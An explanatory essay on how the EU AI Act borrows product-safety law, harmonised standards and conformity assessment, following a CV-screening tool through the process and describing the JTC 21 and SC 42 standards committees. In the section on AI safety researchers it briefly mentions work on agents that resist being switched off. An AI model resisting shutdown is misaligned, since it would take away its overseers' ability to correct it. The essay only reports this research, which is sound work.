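# Product-safety law and technical standards in the regulation of general-purpose AI

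## European product-safety law and its extension to AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and binds companies directly in all 27 member states. A few of its provisions ban certain uses of AI. Much of the rest covers uses in which a mistake could damage someone's health or deprive them of their job or liberty. For these uses, the Act adopts a method that the EU had already applied for decades to toys, lifts and machinery. The law sets broad requirements, and private standards committees write the technical detail. The manufacturer then checks its own product, sometimes with an outside inspector, and puts a CE mark on it.

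*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by law professors Kaminski and Selbst, observes that the Act puts AI systems in the same legal category as elevators and children's toys, although many of these systems do the work of a bureaucracy. Lawyers still dispute whether the category fits.

### From detailed directives to the New Legislative Framework

European law on goods began with what officials now call the "Old Approach". The Slovenian certification body SIQ, in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), repeats the European Commission's account of this approach, in which detailed texts contained every technical and administrative requirement. These texts were slow to produce because ministers had to agree on them unanimously, product by product. A directive that fixed dimensions and materials could be out of date soon after they signed it. In the meantime,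 each country kept its own rules, and a manufacturer who wanted to sell across the common market had to satisfy all of them.

In May 1985 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". From then on, product laws would contain only essential requirements, which are legal duties that state a result and leave the technical means open. A law on lifts, for example, can require that the cabin not fall freely if a cable breaks, and engineers can work out which brake achieves that. When brakes improve, the engineers revise their standard and the legislature does not have to amend the law.

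The New Approach left much to the people who checked products, and the EU overhauled the system of checks in 2008. According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the purpose was to strengthen monitoring by outside inspectors before sale and by public authorities afterwards. Regulation 765/2008 created a legal basis for accrediting the inspectors and put the rules on the CE mark in one place. Decision 768/2008 provides common definitions and model clauses for use in later product laws. Together they form the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Regulation 1025/2012 governs standardisation, and Regulation 2019/1020 updated the rules for the authorities that police the market.

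The AI Act copies this template closely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists more than a dozen of the Act's working terms, among them "provider", "placing on the market" and "substantial modification", whose legal meaning comes from the 2008 Decision. Lawyers interpreting these terms in the AI Act may well find them explained in guidance on other products, such as toys.

### How a product gets its CE mark

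Once a law has set its essential requirements, the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of three European standards organisations: CEN (most subjects), CENELEC (electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). The request identifies the legal provisions that need technical support and sets target dates. Experts who join through their national standards bodies then write the draft. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions, because an assessor will later have to decide which sentences are binding. An annex maps each clause of the standard to the legal provision it supports, and consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping. Finally, the national standards bodies vote on the draft.

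A standard that has passed this vote has no special legal force until the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day it is a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity. In its guidance on AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. If a maker has followed the standard, the authority must show that the product breaks the law.

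The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. The maker also remains bound by the law itself. The standard is voluntary, at least on paper, and a company may devise its own way of meeting the essential requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, doubt that this freedom means much, because essential requirements are often too vague to apply directly and following the standard is cheaper and safer. A toymaker who ignored the separate standards for trampolines or children's chemistry sets, for example, would have to persuade an inspector from first principles that the toy met the essential requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore expected the real rule-making for AI to happen in the standards committees.

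The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure by which the maker shows before sale that the product meets the requirements. The 2008 Decision sets out a range of procedures. The lightest is internal control, in which the maker does everything itself. In more demanding procedures, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, examines the product or the maker's quality system. Most notified bodies are private certification firms, and the maker chooses which one to use. Some are very large, such as the German and Austrian TÜV groups, while others specialize in one trade, such as the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies elevators. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that outsiders know little about what these firms do in practice, partly because the firms outsource so much of their work.

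The menu of procedures reflects the view that manufacturers know their products best. The 2008 Decision describes the manufacturer as "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". A toy maker, for example, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and can then sell the toy anywhere in the EU without further national hurdles. No official approves the toy, whereas a public agency examines the evidence for a new drug and decides whether it may go on sale.

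After a product goes on sale, each member state's market surveillance authorities can ask for the maker's documents and order the maker to correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. The method therefore depends on trusting makers at the start and on the authorities' ability to catch the cases where that trust was misplaced.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

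The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly on the basis of Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The proposal adopted the main features of the NLF: essential requirements, conformity assessment by the provider (the company that develops a system and places it on the market), harmonised standards, and surveillance by national authorities. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* remarks that the text referred to fundamental rights unusually often for a law of this kind.

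The Act's full requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that another EU law already regulates and requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, so the same software can be high-risk in a personnel department and unregulated in a card game.

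Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set the essential requirements for high-risk AI systems. The provider must run a risk-management process, govern its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must give users instructions, design for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written company procedures with thirteen elements, including design control and the reporting of serious incidents.

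Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, which roughly match the articles just listed. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that draws on the international committee SC 42. If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, which also carry the presumption. These are slightly more binding than standards because a provider who departs from them must justify its alternative as equivalent. Article 43 determines whether the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, under Annex VI, or a notified body does, under Annex VII.

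Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that product laws normally impose the same requirements on every product in their scope and vary only the strictness of the checks. The AI Act, though modelled on these laws, also varies the requirements, and leaves most AI systems with few or none.

### A CV-screening tool from design to recall

Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and gives the employer a ranked list. Under the EU AI Act, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

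Recruitment is listed in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk by default. Article 6 exempts systems that play only a minor part in a human decision, such as those that perform a "narrow procedural task", and the provider itself judges whether its system qualifies. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt. The ranking tool almost certainly is not, because the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling in the ordinary legal sense.

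The firm now works through the essential requirements. Article 9 requires it to list foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One obvious risk is that the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women or older applicants. The firm has to test for this, reduce the risk, and judge whether what remains is acceptable. Article 10 requires its training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will score, so the firm needs to reassess a model trained on applicants in one country before selling it in another. To look for bias, the firm may need data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act permits this use where it is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

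Suppose the tests show that the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 qualified men and 24 of every 100 qualified women. The Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether that gap is acceptable. A harmonised standard could at least specify how to measure the gap and record the result. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that general AI standards can go much further, because sensible thresholds differ between sectors, and they would leave the figures to additional standards for particular fields. Until there is such a standard for recruitment, the firm has to decide for itself whether the gap is acceptable and be able to defend its decision later.

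The remaining articles require the provider to document the tool's design, data and test results, and to build the tool so that it logs its own operation. The provider must also give the employer instructions that cover how accurate the tool is, how it performs on particular groups of people and how much human checking it needs. The employer must follow these instructions and assign oversight to competent staff. This hand-over is a weak point because the provider decides how much oversight to ask for, and a provider that wants an attractive product has some reason to ask for little.

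The firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. If the firm has followed a cited standard, the tool is presumed to conform. If no such standard exists, the firm assesses the tool against the text of the law. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches a digital CE mark, registers the tool in a public EU database and starts selling it.

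After the sale the firm keeps collecting data on how the tool behaves. The employer also monitors it, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells applicants that a high-risk system is being used in the decision about them. If something goes seriously wrong, the employer must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authority. The authority can demand the training and test data and the documentation, which the firm must keep for ten years. If it finds a breach, it can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall. A large company that breaches its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

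A rejected job applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the decision. The AI Act gives her no right to sue the provider or the employer, so she would have to seek compensation under discrimination or data protection law. The Act also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary company that screens CVs does not have it. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the assessment as mandatory for most deployers, but a blog post by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) is closer to the text when it says the duty applies to a narrow class.

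None of this applies to the CV tool yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties but keeps the method. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the delay was partly meant to let companies have the standards before the duties start.

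### When a notified body steps in

The rules are stricter for biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If no standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes that role, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which reproduces the legal text. This will usually be a data protection authority, an unusual arrangement in a family of laws that leaves assessment to manufacturers and private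 firms.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2021 that quite possibly nobody would ever need the notified bodies specific to the AI Act, although the proposal described them at length. Once standards covered biometric systems, their providers could assess themselves, as other providers could, and the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the Act applied. But if the biometric standards are still missing when the duties begin, every provider of such a system will need an outside assessor.

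For the CV tool, the missing standards have the opposite effect. Its provider uses internal control whether or not standards exist, so a delay leaves the provider without a technical benchmark and does not trigger an outside inspection. This is the lightest supervision the Act allows for a high-risk system, and it applies to nearly everything in Annex III outside biometrics, including critical infrastructure. Kaminski and Selbst found its use for critical infrastructure even more surprising than the treatment of rights.

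### Whether product safety can protect fundamental rights

A safety engineer and a discrimination lawyer would assess the gap between 24 and 30 shortlisted applicants differently. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An engineer reduces that risk to an acceptable level, and the product can lawfully be sold with some risk remaining. A lawyer asks whether the tool puts women at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it. An employer that cannot justify such a disadvantage has broken the law, even if the tool makes fewer mistakes than the managers it replaced.

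Almada and Petit make the best-known argument about this difference in *The EU AI Act* (2025). They describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and argue that the mixture can fail if it does not account for how differently the two are built. In an earlier abstract under the same title, they wrote more bluntly that the law risked delivering too little of both.

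They organise the case around three themes from the study of law and technology. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to move faster than the rules for it. Product-safety law addresses this by moving detail into standards, which committees can revise without a new statute. This works well for the strength of a lift cable but less well for the meaning of a right, which judges work out slowly, case by case. An engineer who turns today's understanding of a right into a test procedure may stop that understanding from developing.

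A legal framework makes some features of a technology easier to see than others. Product-safety law draws attention to a CV-scoring tool's accuracy rate, data set and instruction manual. It makes it harder to see when an employer never reads applications below a certain score, though that habit may do more damage than the model's errors. Almada and Petit called the corresponding problem "a mismatch between means and ends" in the 2022 preprint of *The EU AI Act*.

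The last is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep doing what they were set up to do. Market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules, and many of them have always dealt with defective goods. Finland chose its Transport and Communications Agency as the contact point for the Act. But Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which know a great deal about rights, and other countries planned new bodies. Kaminski and Selbst therefore expect enforcement to vary a lot between countries, which is awkward for a law whose purpose is a single market.

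Other critics object to the role of the standards committees. Even an ordinary safety standard involves a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, and consumer groups have long lacked the money and expertise to take part fully in writing it. Under the AI Act, the same committees must also deal with discrimination and privacy. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they produce. EU case law also limits how far the Commission can delegate rule-making power to private bodies, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the value judgements involved in the AI Act might make this problem acute for the whole New Legislative Framework (NLF).

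The case for combining the two traditions starts with the EU's legal powers. The EU has only the powers that its treaties confer, and these include no general power to legislate to protect fundamental rights. They do include a broad power over the internal market, and product safety is the most established use of that power. Product-safety law also had a working system of enforcement and compliance. Every member state had market surveillance authorities, and companies that made medical devices or machinery already knew the procedure. A wholly new regime would have taken years to reach that point.

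I find a further argument more persuasive because it concerns people like the rejected applicant. Rights law mostly depends on somebody complaining, but she does not know how the tool scored her or everyone else, so she cannot compare the results. The provider's duties under the AI Act produce that evidence before any dispute arises, and Article 77 lets the national bodies that protect fundamental rights request it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the discrimination directives and the General Data Protection Regulation also remain in force. On this view, the AI Act has a limited role, and critics who judge it as a bill of rights are applying the wrong test. The Oxford post similarly argues for understanding the Act "on its own institutional terms".

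That defence holds only if the evidence is reliable, and here the Act's design is hard to justify. Outside assessors often check AI that threatens physical safety inside an already regulated product, but providers mostly do their own assessment of AI that threatens rights. The product-safety tradition did not require this difference, since the assessment procedures set out in 2008 include review by notified bodies. The EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment but did not get it. The weakest part of the arrangement therefore looks more like a political choice within product-safety law than proof that the two traditions cannot be combined.

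Outside assessors might not have known what to look for. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety, and concludes that regulators will have to learn fast while they enforce. TÜV inspectors can draw on generations of experience with boiler failures, but nobody has a comparable record for ranking software. A certificate issued without one might reassure people more than it should.

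All sides of this dispute assume that someone can name the system's purpose. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, which have separate rules in its Chapter V.

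## The standards committees that took up AI

Engineers had been writing AI standards for more than three years when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. They wrote for companies that wanted a shared vocabulary and an orderly way to run AI projects, and no law depended on the standards. The Act created a demand for stricter standards, precise enough for a company to use them to show it had obeyed the law. A second committee took on the job of writing these, and it has had to work out how far the earlier standards meet the new need.

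### SC 42 and JTC 21

The older committee is SC 42, which JTC 1 set up in 2017 to deal with AI. JTC 1 is the joint committee on information technology of two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. Participating members vote, while observing members only comment. Each voting country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

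CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission's proposal. The Danish standards body runs the secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee adopts international texts, including those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or values call for them. The Commission left ETSI, the third European standards organisation, out of its request. The EU reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

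Five working groups draft the standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tracks their projects for outsiders. One group handles strategy. Another writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The rest cover engineering matters such as data sets and bias, "trustworthiness" (human oversight, transparency, accuracy and robustness), and cybersecurity. The work is slow partly because so many people comment on it. A committee draft of the risk-management standard drew more than 1,300 comments in 2025, and each had to be resolved.

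An engineer who joins through her national standards body usually pays it a fee. In a working group she speaks for herself or her employer, and the group settles the wording by consensus. National bodies then open the finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and later hold a formal vote. Large countries carry more weight in this vote than small ones, unlike in SC 42. Since a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, only the national bodies of EU and other European Economic Area countries decide on standards the Commission has requested. British, Swiss and Turkish experts can help draft these standards, but their national bodies have no say in adopting them. Once a European standard passes, every national body must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

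### How an international text becomes a European one

Writing a standard from scratch takes years, so European committees prefer to start from an existing text. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN can adopt a finished ISO standard in full, or the two organisations can develop a text together, with one leading and both voting on the result. JTC 21 has used joint development for several projects led by ISO, including a standard for the event logs of AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, and a three-part standard on functional safety, ISO/IEC 22440.

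Companies that sell worldwide benefit when the European text matches the international one, because a single compliance programme then covers both. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global players want European standards to stay as close to international ones as possible, and that many stakeholders prefer descriptions of best practice to requirements an authority can enforce.

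The agreement also lets countries outside the EU shape standards that may later have legal effect inside it. The European Commission can guard against this by refusing to cite them. It prefers to use international standards but asks for new ones where the existing text does not match the Act, and it applied that test to SC 42's best-known document.

### What the engineers brought

SC 42 has published dozens of documents, of which four matter most here.

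ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the vocabulary. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for a set of "human-defined objectives". The AI Act's definition is wider because it covers both explicit and implicit objectives, which can include a goal that a model picked up in training and nobody wrote down. The standard was published a few months before ChatGPT was released. ETUC reported that by September 2025 SC 42 was balloting amendments to add generative AI to the standard and to its companion on machine learning, ISO/IEC 23053. Many other standards take their terms from these two.

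ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard that many corporate risk departments follow, for use with AI. It keeps the same steps and adds examples of where AI risk comes from and when in a system's life to look for it. It contains only guidance, phrased with "should", and that alone disqualifies it as a harmonised standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

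ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) contains requirements that an auditor can check a company against. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its own work. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Top management adopts an AI policy, staff assess risks and choose controls, internal auditors look for failures, and management reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists controls, and a company may leave some out if it justifies this in writing.

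The fourth document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), comes from a different profession, functional safety, whose engineers make sure that protective functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, work when needed. They are used to specifying every function in advance and estimating how often it will fail, but a neural network has neither a full specification nor a well-understood failure rate. The report therefore grades an AI component by its role, from taking part in a safety decision to having no effect on safety, and sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, existing safety standards suffice. In Class II they do not, but engineers can name other methods that would give adequate assurance. In Class III, nobody knows of such methods. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements, and the joint project ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to supply them.

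### Two meanings of "risk"

These documents do not all define risk in the same way. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. The effect may be good or bad, so an unexpectedly successful product launch also counts. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the manual for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, in almost the same words as the AI Act. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 follow the ISO 31000 tradition, while TR 5469 follows that of Guide 51.

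The difference can change a decision. Suppose 1,000 qualified women apply in a year to the firm whose CV-screening tool shortlists 30 of every 100 qualified men and 24 of every 100 qualified women. The tool shortlists 240 of the women, 60 fewer than at the men's rate. The firm estimates a one-in-fifty chance that the gap leads to a claim costing €500,000, an expected loss of €10,000, while retraining the model would cost €40,000. A risk manager who looks only at the firm's financial objectives could record the risk and accept it. Under the Act's definition, the firm must assess how likely the 60 women are to lose an interview because of the tool and how serious that loss is, regardless of the size of its own legal bill.

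A defender of ISO 31000 would answer that a firm can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and the 60 women would then count in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by requiring a company to assess how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, and to take the result into account when it assesses its risks. But the company still sets its own objectives and its own criteria for what risk to accept. The Act limits that choice by specifying that health, safety and fundamental rights must be protected.

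The JRC saw the same problem across most of the international work. It wrote that existing standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that standards for the Act should focus on risks to individuals. It also wanted these standards to cover the product, from first design to monitoring in use, as well as the organisation that makes it. It suggested harmonised standards from other product-safety laws as a reference, though these offer little help with fundamental rights.

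By January 2025, the European Commission had concluded that 42001 did not align with the Act. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says this is because the standard treats risk as organisational risk. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two systems also differ in overall purpose. Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system that keeps high-risk products in line with the law, whereas 42001 helps an organisation manage its AI to pursue its own goals. The Commission therefore asked for a new quality-management standard, which became EN 18286.

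JTC 21 still took up 42001, and national bodies accepted a proposal to adopt it directly as a European standard by 21 votes to none, with 5 abstentions, according to ETUC. The two decisions are compatible because national bodies can adopt a European standard that the Commission never cites. A company may find the result confusing, since it could follow every clause of a European standard on AI management and have no presumption that it meets the management duties in the European AI law.

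Writing separate European standards duplicates some existing work. Bisconti and Galisai point out that existing management-system standards already contain many of the processes the Act needs, and they advise European drafters to reuse those clauses wherever the Act adds no requirements. Internal audits and document control, for example, hardly need a European version. The Commission had little room to compromise on the definition of risk, however, because a firm could have followed the international text and still accepted a danger to other people that the Act requires it to reduce.

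### What a 42001 certificate shows

AI developers have used certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of responsible conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and several large cloud companies have certificates too. A private auditor paid by the company issues the certificate after reading policies and records, interviewing staff and sampling evidence that the company follows its routines. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

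A customer can infer from such a certificate that, for the activities named in its scope, the laboratory has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them by a written procedure, and follows up on failures it finds. This has some value, because a company without these routines would struggle to keep any safety promise, and the audit gives someone outside the company a reason to examine them.

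An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show whether a particular model is safe. The standard contains no test of what a model can do and no level of danger at which a company must withhold one. One certified laboratory could release a model that another would withhold, because each follows its own criteria. A company may also certify only the part of its business that serves corporate customers and leave out the research group that trains new models.

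The first auditors to certify AI management systems worked under general rules for management-system audits, because it was only in 2025 that SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify these systems. A provider of high-risk systems that holds a certificate still has to show by other means that it meets Article 17. That article does not apply to a laboratory that supplies only a general-purpose model.

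### AI safety researchers on the committees

Most people on these committees came from industry, certification or consumer protection. A few came from AI safety research, which mainly studies the risk that very capable systems may act against their developers' intentions. The most visible AI safety organizations on the committees have been two small non-profits, AI Standards Lab and SaferAI.

AI Standards Lab set out to write text that committees could use. One of its members, the engineer Koen Holtman, had earlier published on how to design an AI agent that does not resist being switched off. In 2024 Holtman, Rokas Gipiškis and others published *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, a long catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what developers can do about it. They put it in the public domain, so standards bodies,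 which need rights over every sentence they print, can reuse its text.

SaferAI, a French group founded by Siméon Campos, argued that AI developers should adopt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under its 2025 proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer should decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate, then translate that figure into measurable limits on a model's capabilities and minimum strengths for its safeguards. The developer should do most of this before the final training run. The framework applies the approach of Guide 51 to AI, and it fits the Act's definition of risk much better than 42001 does.

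These ideas are difficult to trace through JTC 21 because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot see who proposed a clause or who struck it out. ETUC did report in September 2025 that the risk-management standard's catalogue of risks, at first an annex, would become a separate document. Public information does not show whether this catalogue draws on the one from AI Standards Lab. Moving it out of the standard may make it easier to update or to ignore.

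The larger limit was that the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and, as the JRC notes, leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Standards must still work for a high-risk system that contains such a model, for example a recruitment tool built on a chatbot's underlying model. But a committee had no mandate to regulate what a laboratory does before it releases a model, even if that was what worried a researcher who came to it.

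### Who sits in the room

The same secrecy makes it hard to settle the dispute over whether large technology companies control the committee. JTC 21 publishes no list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and public documents for people who claimed to take part, and found 143. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, or 55 percent in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

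The European Commission conceded in January 2025 that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026 it had changed its position, citing a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

Both numbers are uncertain. The Observatory could find only people who advertise their committee work, which consultants have a commercial reason to do, and the Commission's list had more than 200 names. The survey depends on how members described themselves, and a self-employed consultant might well have chosen "independent". Its full results are on an internal platform. The Commission cannot check them against the membership list, because that list gives the national body that sent each expert but not the expert's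 employer.

The Observatory's figures also support its headline about Big Tech less than they first appear to. More than half of the corporate representatives it found worked for European firms, most of which sent one person each. American corporations sent nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, about thirteen people, and civil society sent roughly as many.

Headcounts may not show how the influence works, though. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that a company with branches in several countries can join the national body in each of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." In a group that works by consensus, seven similar comments look like broad agreement. Participants give their name and country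 at meetings, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties described a less obvious advantage for companies. Drafting often starts with no text and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. Everyone else then argues about changes to that text. If the final standard stays close to the policy, the company has little left to do to comply. A company can do this without a majority or bad faith if it has a document ready at the right time and staff with the hours to defend it.

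Unions and consumer groups have a larger role than critics sometimes suggest. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation, and the European Commission reports that all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for much of this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. None of the four can vote on whether to adopt a standard, because only national bodies can.

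Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?", an objection that a better balance of seats would not resolve. Hallensleben partly agreed, saying that standards tend to describe a process more than an outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that carries out every prescribed step to find and correct bias in its data and still sells a system that discriminates.

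### Two court rulings and an inquiry

In October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so secrecy matters more than it would if they were only private advice. The case began when the floors of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite. An Irish court asked how to interpret the European standard for such stone, and the Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret a text written by a private body. It held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. One of its reasons was that the Commission requests harmonised standards, subjects their drafting to "detailed monitoring" and publishes their references.

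The second ruling, which followed from the first, concerned a request by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused the request because standards bodies own the copyright and earn part of their income from sales. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission (C-588/21 P) and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

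Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same reasoning should apply to the drafting stage, and complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients, as the Commission's rules for its own expert groups would suggest. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her first letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she quoted the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. She found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

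In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission conceded that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said that its earlier statement had concerned only technical content. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission has also decided to have its own staff do the final legal check of the AI standards, although it can use outside consultants for this. It still refused to release drafts, minutes or agendas. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not cover them, because a standard has legal effects only after citation, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

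This is a fair reading of what the Court decided, but the Court had not been asked about drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, makes this point, noting that the judges took no position on whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. Publishing only the final rule lets people comply with it but gives them no chance to change it beforehand.

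CEN and CENELEC replied in an annex to the Commission's answer. They pointed to the public enquiry that every draft must pass, and to a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said was more than they usually do. Their confidentiality rules are a little narrower than the Observatory's report implied. The report quoted the code of conduct as a ban on revealing who takes part, but the full clause applies when a participant uses information that is not in the official minutes, and it does not apply if there is consent. The rule on working documents is broader and bars sharing them outside the standards organisations.

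The Commission's best argument was that its expert-group model would not work for a standards committee. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would bar every engineer who works for an AI company, and a committee without those engineers would write standards that nobody could apply. But this rebuts only one part of the Observatory's request, because the Commission could ask for a public list of members, their employers and their clients without excluding anyone.

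Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her assessment, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

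The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but did not judge the committee, because her mandate covers EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions are not binding. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it funds part of their work and writes the requests that set their reporting duties. The EU's legislators have more leverage, and could add a duty to publish membership lists to Regulation 1025/2012, the law under which the standards bodies operate. The Commission began preparing a revision of that law in June 2025.

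## Turning the AI Act's requirements into standards

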